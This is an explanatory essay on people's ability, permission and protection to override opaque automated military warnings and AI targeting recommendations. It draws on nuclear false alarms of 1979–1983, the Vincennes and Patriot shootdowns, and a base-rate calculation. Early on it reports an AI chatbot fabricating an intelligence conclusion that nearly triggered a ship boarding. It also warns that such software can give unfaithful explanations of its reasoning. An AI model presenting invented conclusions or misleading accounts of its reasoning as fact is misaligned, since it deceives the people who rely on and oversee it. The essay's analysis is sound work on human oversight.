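# Human override of automated military warnings and targeting recommendations that cannot be explained

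## What does it mean to have a right to override a military system?

Armed forces use software to warn of attacks and suggest targets, but the people who receive these outputs often cannot find out how the software produced them. For example, a targeting analyst might see a satellite image in which the software has drawn a box around a truck to mark it as a possible target, with a confidence score beside it. The analyst does not know what the score measures or whether data from a second sensor supports it, and a commander is waiting. The analyst can pass the target on, hold it back or delete it.

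An override is a person's decision to disregard, reverse or suspend an automated output. If a system marks a truck as a target, an analyst can override it by deleting the target or by holding it back until a drone has taken another look. An analyst who only watches the target go through has not overridden anything, even if the procedure counts as having a "human in the loop". An output is opaque when the responsible person cannot inspect its grounds with the time and access available. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the software. The same output may be opaque to the analyst and clear to an engineer with a week to study it and a high security clearance.

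People sometimes do not know that they are looking at an automated output. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives more detail. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot drew on classified and public data and made up the conclusion, and the analyst used AI again to format the report, which then looked like any other. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, found out where its contents came from and halted the operation. The commanders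 could have refused to act on the report from the start, but for a while they did not know that its conclusion came from a chatbot.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an assessment, a target or a course of action to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish the two by the operator's role, because decision-support systems are designed to let people accept, revise or reject their recommendations.

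What it means to override a system depends mostly on what happens if nobody acts. Nobody fires on a recommended target until someone approves it, but an autonomous weapon fires unless someone intervenes, so overriding it means aborting an engagement that is already under way.

Patriot and Aegis, American air-defence systems from the 1980s, engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically only when operators activate that function, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). More recently, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, invited bids until September 2026 for software that fuses satellite, radar and intelligence data into alerts about space and missile threats. Under its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the alerts should suit an analyst who takes part in each decision, a human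 who supervises, or a fully automated workflow. The buyer has not yet chosen among these arrangements, and a person's power to stop a wrong alert would differ greatly between them.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want this gap closed. They argue that decision support does not leave human judgment intact, because the software ranks and frames the options before any human sees them. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, have a similar worry about the word "support", which implies that the software strengthens the person using it. These concerns are justified, because an analyst who is free to reject any option on a list can still hardly object to the omission of one that never appeared.

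### From sensor to decision in missile warning

An early-warning system uses satellites, radars and computers to detect a possible missile attack and report it to commanders. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the American system from open sources. Much of that system is secret, so some of their account is inference.

A missile warning begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars, which track objects in flight. Aircraft with their own radars fill gaps. Nobody can override the system at this stage because no information has reached a person.

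Computers compare sensor signals with preset thresholds, such as a heat signature of a certain strength or a ballistic path. The software itself rejects any signal below the threshold and raises no alert. In the United States, it also raises no alert for a signal that only one sensor system has detected. This second rule requires independent confirmation, meaning support from a source that does not share the first source's sensors, data or software. In nuclear warning it is called dual phenomenology. Saltini and colleagues describe it in one place as a condition for an alert and in another as a condition for responding to an attack. Under the first description the crew never sees a track that rests on one sensor, while under the second they see it but have to wait for confirmation.

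Whoever sets the thresholds is choosing between two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of a threat or target that is not there, and a miss is a failure to report one that is. With the same sensors and software, a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Both errors have consequences. In air defence, for instance, a false alarm can use up an interceptor, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a perpetual shortage of interceptors. But a person can override only the false alarm, because a miss puts nothing on the screen.

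Alerts travel over secure channels to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where senior officials compare them with other sources. These officials are the first people in the chain who can reject an alert as false. They can also pass it upward with a warning that they doubt it. In 1983, a Soviet duty officer reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm. People at this stage also supply judgment that detection software may lack. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software may be good at detecting a launch, but deciding whether the launch is a threat takes an understanding of the political and military situation.

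If the alert is not dismissed, other software calculates trajectories, points of impact and the time left, and presents possible responses. Commanders and their staff can dispute the calculation or the options. The president alone decides, and may wait or refuse to act. Waiting uses up the time available under a plan of launch under attack, which means launching nuclear missiles after warning of an incoming strike and before it lands. Amoroso and colleagues put the usual time from launch to impact at less than 30 minutes, and every earlier step uses some of it. After the president gives an order, people lower in the chain of command check that it is genuine, and two of them must act together to carry it out. Saltini and colleagues describe no step at which these people reassess the warning.

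### From sensor to decision in targeting

Rosen and Anderson-Samways work through an invented but realistic case in which intelligence analysts tell software to find targets in an area. The software combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by people living nearby. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians for each target.

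A targeting analyst now chooses from the list, and is the first person who can refuse. The analyst asks for ways to strike the chosen target, and the software pairs aircraft or guns with munitions. When the analyst learns that the target is about to move, they ask for a new plan that uses only forces already on the scene. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast and gives a revised estimate of civilian harm. The authorising commander, another officer and a military lawyer weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. Any of them can object, and the commander makes the decision with advice from the lawyer.

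The steps leading to a strike depend on the weapon. For artillery, the main American system sends the target data and the fire order to the gun units once a human has approved, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Planned air strikes go through a slower, 72-hour process in which staff nominate and rank targets, choose weapons, assign aircraft and crews, and write a tasking order for the day's flights. Many people therefore see a doubtful target before it is struck.

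Decision support is appealing largely because it cuts this work. In 2022 an American army corps used 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Most of the 2,000 presumably moved information around and had no formal say over any target, so the number of people who could object has not fallen a hundredfold. Still, a clerk who copies coordinates by hand may notice that they belong to a hospital, and automating the transfer removes that chance to catch the error.

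### The systems in use

The best-known systems differ in what they put in front of a person.

| System | User | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | United States | Boxes around possible targets on imagery, and a suggested weapon for each |
| Gospel (Habsora) | Israel | Lists of possible bombing targets, chiefly buildings |
| Lavender | Israel | People marked as suspected militants |
| Delta | Ukraine | A shared digital picture of the battlefield, which units also use to find targets |
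| AI in nuclear warning (planned) | United States | Judgments on whether a signal is a missile, and a merged picture from many sensors |

Palantir's Maven is the system with the most public detail. Its users see yellow outlines around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the Iran war, or about 340 a day.

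What is known about Gospel and Lavender comes largely from the magazines +972 and Local Call, which relied on anonymous military sources. Amoroso and colleagues follow these accounts but call the systems' use "alleged". Lavender's output is hard to check because nobody can see from a picture that a man belongs to an armed group, whereas an analyst can look at a yellow box on an image and see whether there is a truck inside it. One source described a check that took about 20 seconds and established only that the target was male.

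The use of AI in nuclear warning is still mostly planned. Agahi cites machine-learning software that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Another proposal is to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. How far the Pentagon has gone is disputed. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration of the newest AI was under way, but part of their evidence was research agreements between AI companies and the nuclear laboratories, which reveal little about warning. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" for now, with some progress in areas such as cybersecurity. Their judgment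 is more recent and probably better, though secrecy prevents outsiders from confirming it.

### Why an output resists explanation

Opacity sometimes comes from the "black box" of machine learning, as people often assume. Older decision aids apply fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues mention a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which an officer could also do by hand. A machine-learning system instead extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Amoroso and colleagues explain that testing can establish how often such a system is right overall, but not what it will do in a particular case, and that it can make mistakes no human observer would make. Better software can remove some of this opacity by showing which features of an image affected the result or by writing out its reasoning. Rosen and Anderson-Samways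 recommend such written reasoning and add that it should be faithful, since a program can produce a plausible account that does not match how it reached the result.

A recommendation can also go unexplained because the reasons for it are secret. Suppose the software marks a house because of an intercepted phone call, and the officer at the screen has no clearance for intercepts. Even if the system were perfectly intelligible, this officer would not learn the reason. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list filtering and redacting information by classification and need to know among the useful functions of decision support, so the software is working as intended when it hides the reason. The people who control the secret can solve the problem by clearing the officer, or by adding someone with clearance to the chain and giving that person a say in the decision.

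Data fusion can also make a recommendation hard to explain. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, according to Palantir, and a person might understand each of them and still not know which ones produced a given box. Better software could do more about this cause than about the others, by recording where each piece of data came from. DIU requires its bidders to provide such a record, which it calls data provenance. The record would also show when two reports that seem to confirm each other came from the same sensor. But it has to stay attached to the conclusion. In the case of the Chinese ship, the trace of the chatbot had vanished by the time the report reached commanders in the usual format.

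An output is opaque to people who lack the time to read its explanation, even when one is readily available. Software can speed up processing, and DIU wants results on the screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that this saves much time in nuclear warning, because the extra time people must spend verifying the software's output may cancel the gain. A missile's flight time limits how long people have to decide in nuclear warning, whereas in targeting commanders often set the pace and could ask for fewer targets.

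Training is the least discussed of the causes. A confidence score of 90 per cent doesn't help someone who has never learned what tests it is based on, and neither does a long explanation in unfamiliar terms. This problem may be common. By Harper's figures, Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, so at least roughly half had used it for less than nine months. A clearer screen would help them a little, but instruction and practice, including practice on cases where the software is wrong, would help more.

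### Ability, permission, duty and protection

People who call for a right to override may mean any of four things, and a soldier can have some of them without the others.

One part of a right to override is the technical ability to do it, which requires a point in the process where a person can stop it. Maven has such a point because the fire order goes out only after a person approves. A system that passes alerts straight to other machines has none unless its designers add one.

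Rank and rules determine who has permission to override a system, which is separate from the ability to do it. A radar operator may have a switch but be allowed to use it only on a superior's order. A commander may be entitled to reject a target but learn of it only after the guns have fired. A procedure that grants permission without ability deserves suspicion because it looks fine on paper.

A duty to disregard a doubtful target goes further than permission to do so, because a person who has the duty does wrong by passing the target on. Such duties come mainly from international humanitarian law, which governs the use of force in armed conflict. They are hard to fulfil when a system's recommendations can't be explained, because the analyst must refuse the bad ones but has no means of telling which those are.

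A right to override includes protection from punishment afterwards, which is the part that written rules most easily leave out. Amoroso and colleagues observe that an operator who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, with likely damage to their career, while an operator who accepts a harmful recommendation can blame the AI. Superiors can add to the pressure. One of the Israeli sources complained that they judged the targeting staff by how many targets they generated. Under such conditions, many people will not use an override even though they have the switch and the permission.

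A meaningful right to override a military system requires that a person be able to override it, be permitted to, and be protected from punishment for doing so. A duty to override would be a separate requirement, because the holder of a right may choose not to use it. The protection must also cover some overrides that turn out to be mistaken. A rule that protected only correct overrides would be worthless to someone who cannot see the reasons for a system's output, because they cannot know in advance whether overriding it will prove correct. The protection need not cover carelessness or disobedience, so anyone reviewing the decision later would have to judge it by what the person knew and did at the time, not by the outcome.

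People may still use the right badly. They may show automation bias, following an automated output more than its reliability warrants, or algorithm aversion, rejecting an automated output that is more reliable than their own judgment. Amoroso and colleagues define automation bias more narrowly, as deference in spite of warning signs or available information to the contrary. On that definition, an analyst who accepts an opaque output may show no bias if nothing contradicts it. One decision is not enough to establish bias under either definition. To judge whether the analyst was right to delete the truck, one would need to know how often the software and analysts have each been right about trucks.

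## What happened when operators doubted or trusted a warning?

No public tally shows how often operators and software have each been right, but some cases in which people had a few minutes to decide whether to believe a warning are well documented. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the easiest to reconstruct because officials wrote memos about them within days, and the government has since declassified many of those memos.

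### How American officers checked a warning

At that time missile warnings reached American commanders through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command with its computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed its results to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, also sent their data directly to all four command posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers.

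Officers discussed a doubtful signal in a telephone conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), based on the two senators' investigation for the Armed Services Committee, describes three levels of conference and gives the number of times each took place.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
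| Missile Display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the command posts | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment | More senior people as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Most display conferences dealt with harmless infrared signals or changes to the sensors, but officers still had to evaluate a possible threat almost twice a week. A display conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference followed, which also started measures to help forces survive an attack, such as preparing aircraft to leave their bases. Under the 1977 procedures, a medium or high assessment from NORAD then led directly to a missile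 attack conference, though nobody had ever convened one as of October 1980.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, counts five threat assessment conferences rather than four because it includes the alarm of 6 June 1980. The auditors are probably wrong, since the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that the alarm stayed below that level.

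On 3 October 1979, a Pentagon duty officer chose not to escalate a missile warning. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call about the alarm and described it to Brzezinski that day in Odom (1979), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the duty officer should have opened a special call that would have brought in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but decided against it, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had in fact detected a spent rocket body falling out of orbit.

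Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while four or five minutes remained. But NORAD reported "system confidence" separately from its own confidence during these conferences, and "system confidence" apparently meant only that the equipment was working properly. A few weeks earlier, another radar had correctly reported a track with high confidence, but it was tracking another object falling from space. An officer who took "high confidence" to mean "probably an attack" would have made a serious mistake even though the equipment was working.

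Even a real missile launch might not be a threat. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so the officers escalated to a threat assessment. The sensors had correctly detected the launch, but the officers still had to work out where the missile was going.

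### 9 November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and both Pentagon centres showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, puts the number at about 1,400 missiles. The best account of the decision is a top-secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, and that they properly started the alert and verification procedures. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

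The people on the call could compare the NORAD display with the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such discrepancies in under a minute, and those at NORAD in about a minute. The conference ruled the attack false in less than six minutes, and nobody called the president.

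By then, some forces had already reacted. NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. Accounts disagree about the nuclear forces. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. In a secret memo written within two weeks of the alarm, Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. The memo deserves more weight on this point than a summary written 36 years later. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but the memo was secret and recent, and it admitted errors in the launch of the other aircraft.

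How the false attack got into the live system is also in dispute. Wright blames a technician who inserted a training tape by mistake, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) blames a test disk. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. It says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow moved into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the failure. In March 1980, four months after the false alarm, he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. His uncertainty is more believable than the simpler explanations, since a wrong tape would have been easy to find and load again. The officers who rejected the warning in six minutes therefore did so without knowing what had gone wrong.

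Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, gives a more frightening version of the night in his 1996 memoir, based on what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a press report, instead describes officials who were sceptical of the alert and did not think it urgent enough to notify top leaders. Both versions could be partly true, because an officer at the Pentagon may have had strong doubts that did not reach Brzezinski. But Gates's account is second-hand and was published long afterwards, and its numbers do not match the 1,400 missiles of that night. They look more like those on SAC's screen the following June.

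The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the alarm in the press and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Six weeks earlier, he had described the chill he felt on the October call. Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet policy, thought that the Soviets had good reason to worry and that Washington was complacent about such alarms.

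NORAD had been testing on its live computers because its request for a separate test system had been turned down for lack of money. It still had no separate system in March 1980, when test data twice entered the warning system as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). One of these errors happened on 6 March, when an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The staff recognised it immediately. They had notified everyone 72 hours in advance, lit warning lights in the command centre and kept a telephone line open throughout the test. They were the only people in the American cases who could explain the false data when they saw it, because they had planned the test.

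### 3 and 6 June 1980: different numbers on different screens

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. In less than two minutes, the SAC controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

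The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes the rest of the sequence. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon duty officer opened a display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment. NORAD reported that the country was not under attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

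Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The officers gave the same reasons in interviews: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and each command post was seeing something different. Officers could notice these problems without understanding the computers, and an officer at SAC needed only a second display and a telephone to do so.

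Doubt did not stop every precaution, and checking with senior people started some of them. The president's emergency aircraft taxied into position before a watch officer held it there, according to Brzezinski (1980). Hart and Goldwater write that the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by letting everyone know there was no threat, but calling it also triggered the standard precautions for such a conference. In the Pacific, a command aircraft prepared for take-off and left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

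After the 3 June alarm, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC saw 2,000 missiles, the alternate centre in Maryland saw 2,020, and SAC's crews again ran to their aircraft and started the engines. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, lists the features that the June alarms shared with a six-second alarm on 28 May. In all of them, the number of missiles jumped suddenly into the hundreds or thousands, and the centres showed different indications at different times. Officers concluded sooner on 6 June that the alarm was false, and the SAC alert lasted 17 minutes, compared with 33 on 3 June.

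NORAD traced the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that turned its results into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, this equipment constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty circuit randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s, so 000 became 002 or 200. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and never showed an attack. It also didn't show what the other posts were receiving, so when SAC called on 3 June, NORAD's staff could only say that their own data showed no attack.

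In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part, and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. But they also noticed an air of confusion after the officers had decided the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. Neither worry was tested, because no attack followed. In July 1980, SAC could still alert its crews under the rules, but only after NORAD had reported at least medium confidence in the system or the sensors had sent a warning directly.

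### 26 September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less information to judge by than the Americans. He was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Tensions were high at the time. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they took for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people on board. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) add in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the United States was openly planning to put new nuclear missiles in Europe.

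Of the sources here, *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the Petrov case most fully. Shortly after midnight, the warning system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. It rated the warning's reliability at the highest level. Petrov checked the readings of other satellites in the network, and they agreed with the first. He tried to get visual confirmation, but the weather prevented it. He then told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later put the odds at 50/50.

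His reasons came mostly from what he knew about the system and war. He had learned to expect an American first strike of hundreds of missiles, and five from a single base made no sense to him. The satellites were new, and he thought the Soviet Union had rushed them into service. The warning's high reliability rating made him more suspicious, because he believed the system could not reach that level in that night's conditions. He also spoke of a gut feeling.

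Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars showed nothing. This was weak evidence of a false alarm when the decision had to be made, because the radars would have detected real missiles only some minutes later, though many retellings treat it as confirmation. The other satellites' agreement with the warning was also weak evidence of a real attack, because they belonged to the same system. Investigators later worked out that sunlight shining into the satellite's infrared sensors had produced the false launches.

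It is also unclear how much Petrov could stop. Warnings went from him to the headquarters of the warning system, then to the General Staff, and then to the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. According to the journalist David Hoffman, whom Unal and colleagues quote, reports were arriving so fast that an automatic alert had gone to the General Staff before Petrov had judged them. Others say only that this was possible. If Hoffman is right, Petrov had no power to block the warning and could only advise people who already had it. His advice may still have mattered a great deal. But the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack rather than on a first warning, so the claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. Nobody kept a log that night, and most of what is known comes from interviews Petrov gave years later.

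The missing log is also central to how the army treated him. His superiors first praised him, then questioned him repeatedly, and finally reprimanded him. Unal and colleagues say the reprimand was for not keeping a log, and WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017) says it was for mistakes in his logbook. None of these accounts says the army punished him for calling the alarm false. Petrov thought the real reason was different. In a 2004 interview he said that decorating him would have meant blaming the designers of the warning system, who had received billions in funding. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* implies that the decision itself damaged his career.

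The official reason for the reprimand is well attested, but the motive behind it rests on Petrov's word. His suspicion is plausible, because he had little chance to write a tidy log during the alarm, and a superior looking for fault would have checked the log first. Whatever the motive, the next officer in his post would have learned that a correct override, in perhaps the most important case on record, brought a reprimand and no medal.

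### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Air-defence crews have less time than missile-warning officers, and their mistakes can kill people immediately. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging gunfire with Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

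The ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the recorded data that the airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But the crew told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending towards them, speeding up and sending a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry suggested that the crew may have been under stress and unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack they already expected, and that this may have played a major part.

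The crew of the USS Vincennes acted against a correct identification, as writers on automation often say, but nobody aboard decided to overrule Aegis. The crew believed they were agreeing with their equipment. The military code they received probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had moved on. The screens gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so someone had to compare readings over time in the middle of a battle.

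They had ways to check. An officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. The frigate USS Sides was tracking it too, and its commander, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged it no threat. Rogers also waited past the range at which he had first planned to fire, and the ship sent several radio warnings that got no answer. But waiting also seemed dangerous. A year earlier, the crew of USS Stark had held fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, whose missiles then killed 37 sailors.

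In 2003, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and trusted a wrong identification. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, the screen at a battery near the Kuwaiti border showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, diving towards the battery. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to base. The Patriot crew fired and killed both people aboard.

A British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the battery lacked the communications to compare its picture with that of other units. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed too, removing the one automatic check that might have contradicted the screen. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft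 if they had delayed firing, because its flight path was about to change. Unlike the officers at SAC, the soldiers thought that any delay might get them killed.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misclassified the fighter as a ballistic missile. By later accounts, it was set to fire automatically, so an order to bring the launchers to readiness was enough to start the engagement. If so, the people involved may not have realised that the order would cause the battery to fire. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's heavily automatic operation and wanted operators to have more control. It also noted that Patriot had faced nine ballistic missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 allied flights, so even a low error rate would eventually lead it to hit a friendly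 aircraft.

### What the successful doubters had in common

The Americans who correctly rejected warnings in 1979 and 1980 usually had evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. NORAD's computers could display false missiles on a screen, but they could not add them to the direct feeds from the satellites and radars. Dual phenomenology also relies on independent evidence. Petrov is a weaker example because he looked for such evidence and found almost none, so he relied on his knowledge of the satellites and of how an American attack ought to look. His reasoning was good, but it could have failed if the enemy had attacked in an unexpected way.

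Except in the March 1980 tests, none of the operators could explain the machine's error when they rejected its warning. Officials spent weeks looking for the faulty circuit behind the June 1980 failure, and the November 1979 failure was never fully explained. A rule that let officers disregard a warning only after finding the fault would have made these operators wait too long.

A plausible explanation can even lead someone to dismiss a correct warning. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant who took their call knew that a flight of American bombers was due from California. This gave him good reason to doubt the warning, but he had no independent way to test it, and he told the soldiers not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor.

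The missile-warning officers could also take useful steps while they were unsure. SAC could start its aircraft engines and shut them down again, so its controller never had to choose between believing the screen and ignoring it. The Patriot crew could only fire or hold fire, and holding fire looked riskier to them. The difference between having one minute to decide and having thirty probably explains as much about these cases as the quality of anyone's judgment, because independent evidence is of little use to someone who has no time to look at it.

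### A selected sample

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so they are a poor guide to how often operators judge warnings correctly. Hart and Goldwater learned from NORAD that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such incidents before June 1980. The alarm of 28 May 1980 became public only when the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. The Petrov incident became public only in the 1990s, through a Soviet general's memoirs. Other officers may have trusted a false warning for some minutes without consequence, and nobody wrote it down.

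The nuclear cases also have a more basic selection bias, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Everyone who doubted a warning of one was therefore bound to be right, and an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the screen would have had the same perfect record as Petrov. The cases cannot show how well these officers would have recognised a real attack, and they would make a policy of encouraging more doubt look good whether or not it was wise. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, similarly points out that the American alarms occurred in calm periods. The officers might have been much quicker to believe their screens if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if there had been a crisis.

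In air defence, by contrast, the cases that get studied tend to be failures. Inquiries examined the Vincennes and the two Patriot shootdowns because people died. If a Patriot battery saw a false missile on its screen in 2003 and held its fire, there was no crash for a board of inquiry to investigate.

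## How likely must a warning be before anyone acts on it?

An officer who doubts a warning has to judge how likely it is to be real and how high that probability must be to justify a response. Both can be calculated from a few numbers using standard formulas, but finding the numbers is much harder than doing the calculation.

### One alarm

The starting point is the base rate: how often the reported event really occurs, before any alarm. Bayes' rule turns that figure into a probability after the alarm:

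posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds, and the posterior odds are the odds of an attack after the alarm sounds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the alarm is to sound when there is an attack than when there is none.

These numbers are illustrative, because no government publishes the real ones. Suppose that on a given occasion the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the occasions without one. The likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 0.1, or 990. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99,999 by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 101, so the chance that the alarm is real is about 1 per cent.

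Counting gives the same answer. Ten million such occasions would include 100 attacks. The sensor would catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

This sensor is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Operators can easily confuse the two figures. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a warning system will correctly report "no attack" over and over, which persuades people that it is more accurate than it is.

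Detecting more attacks would hardly help the officer. Even if the sensor caught every attack, an alarm would have only a 1 per cent chance of being real. Cutting false alarms to a tenth of their current rate would raise that chance to about 9 per cent.

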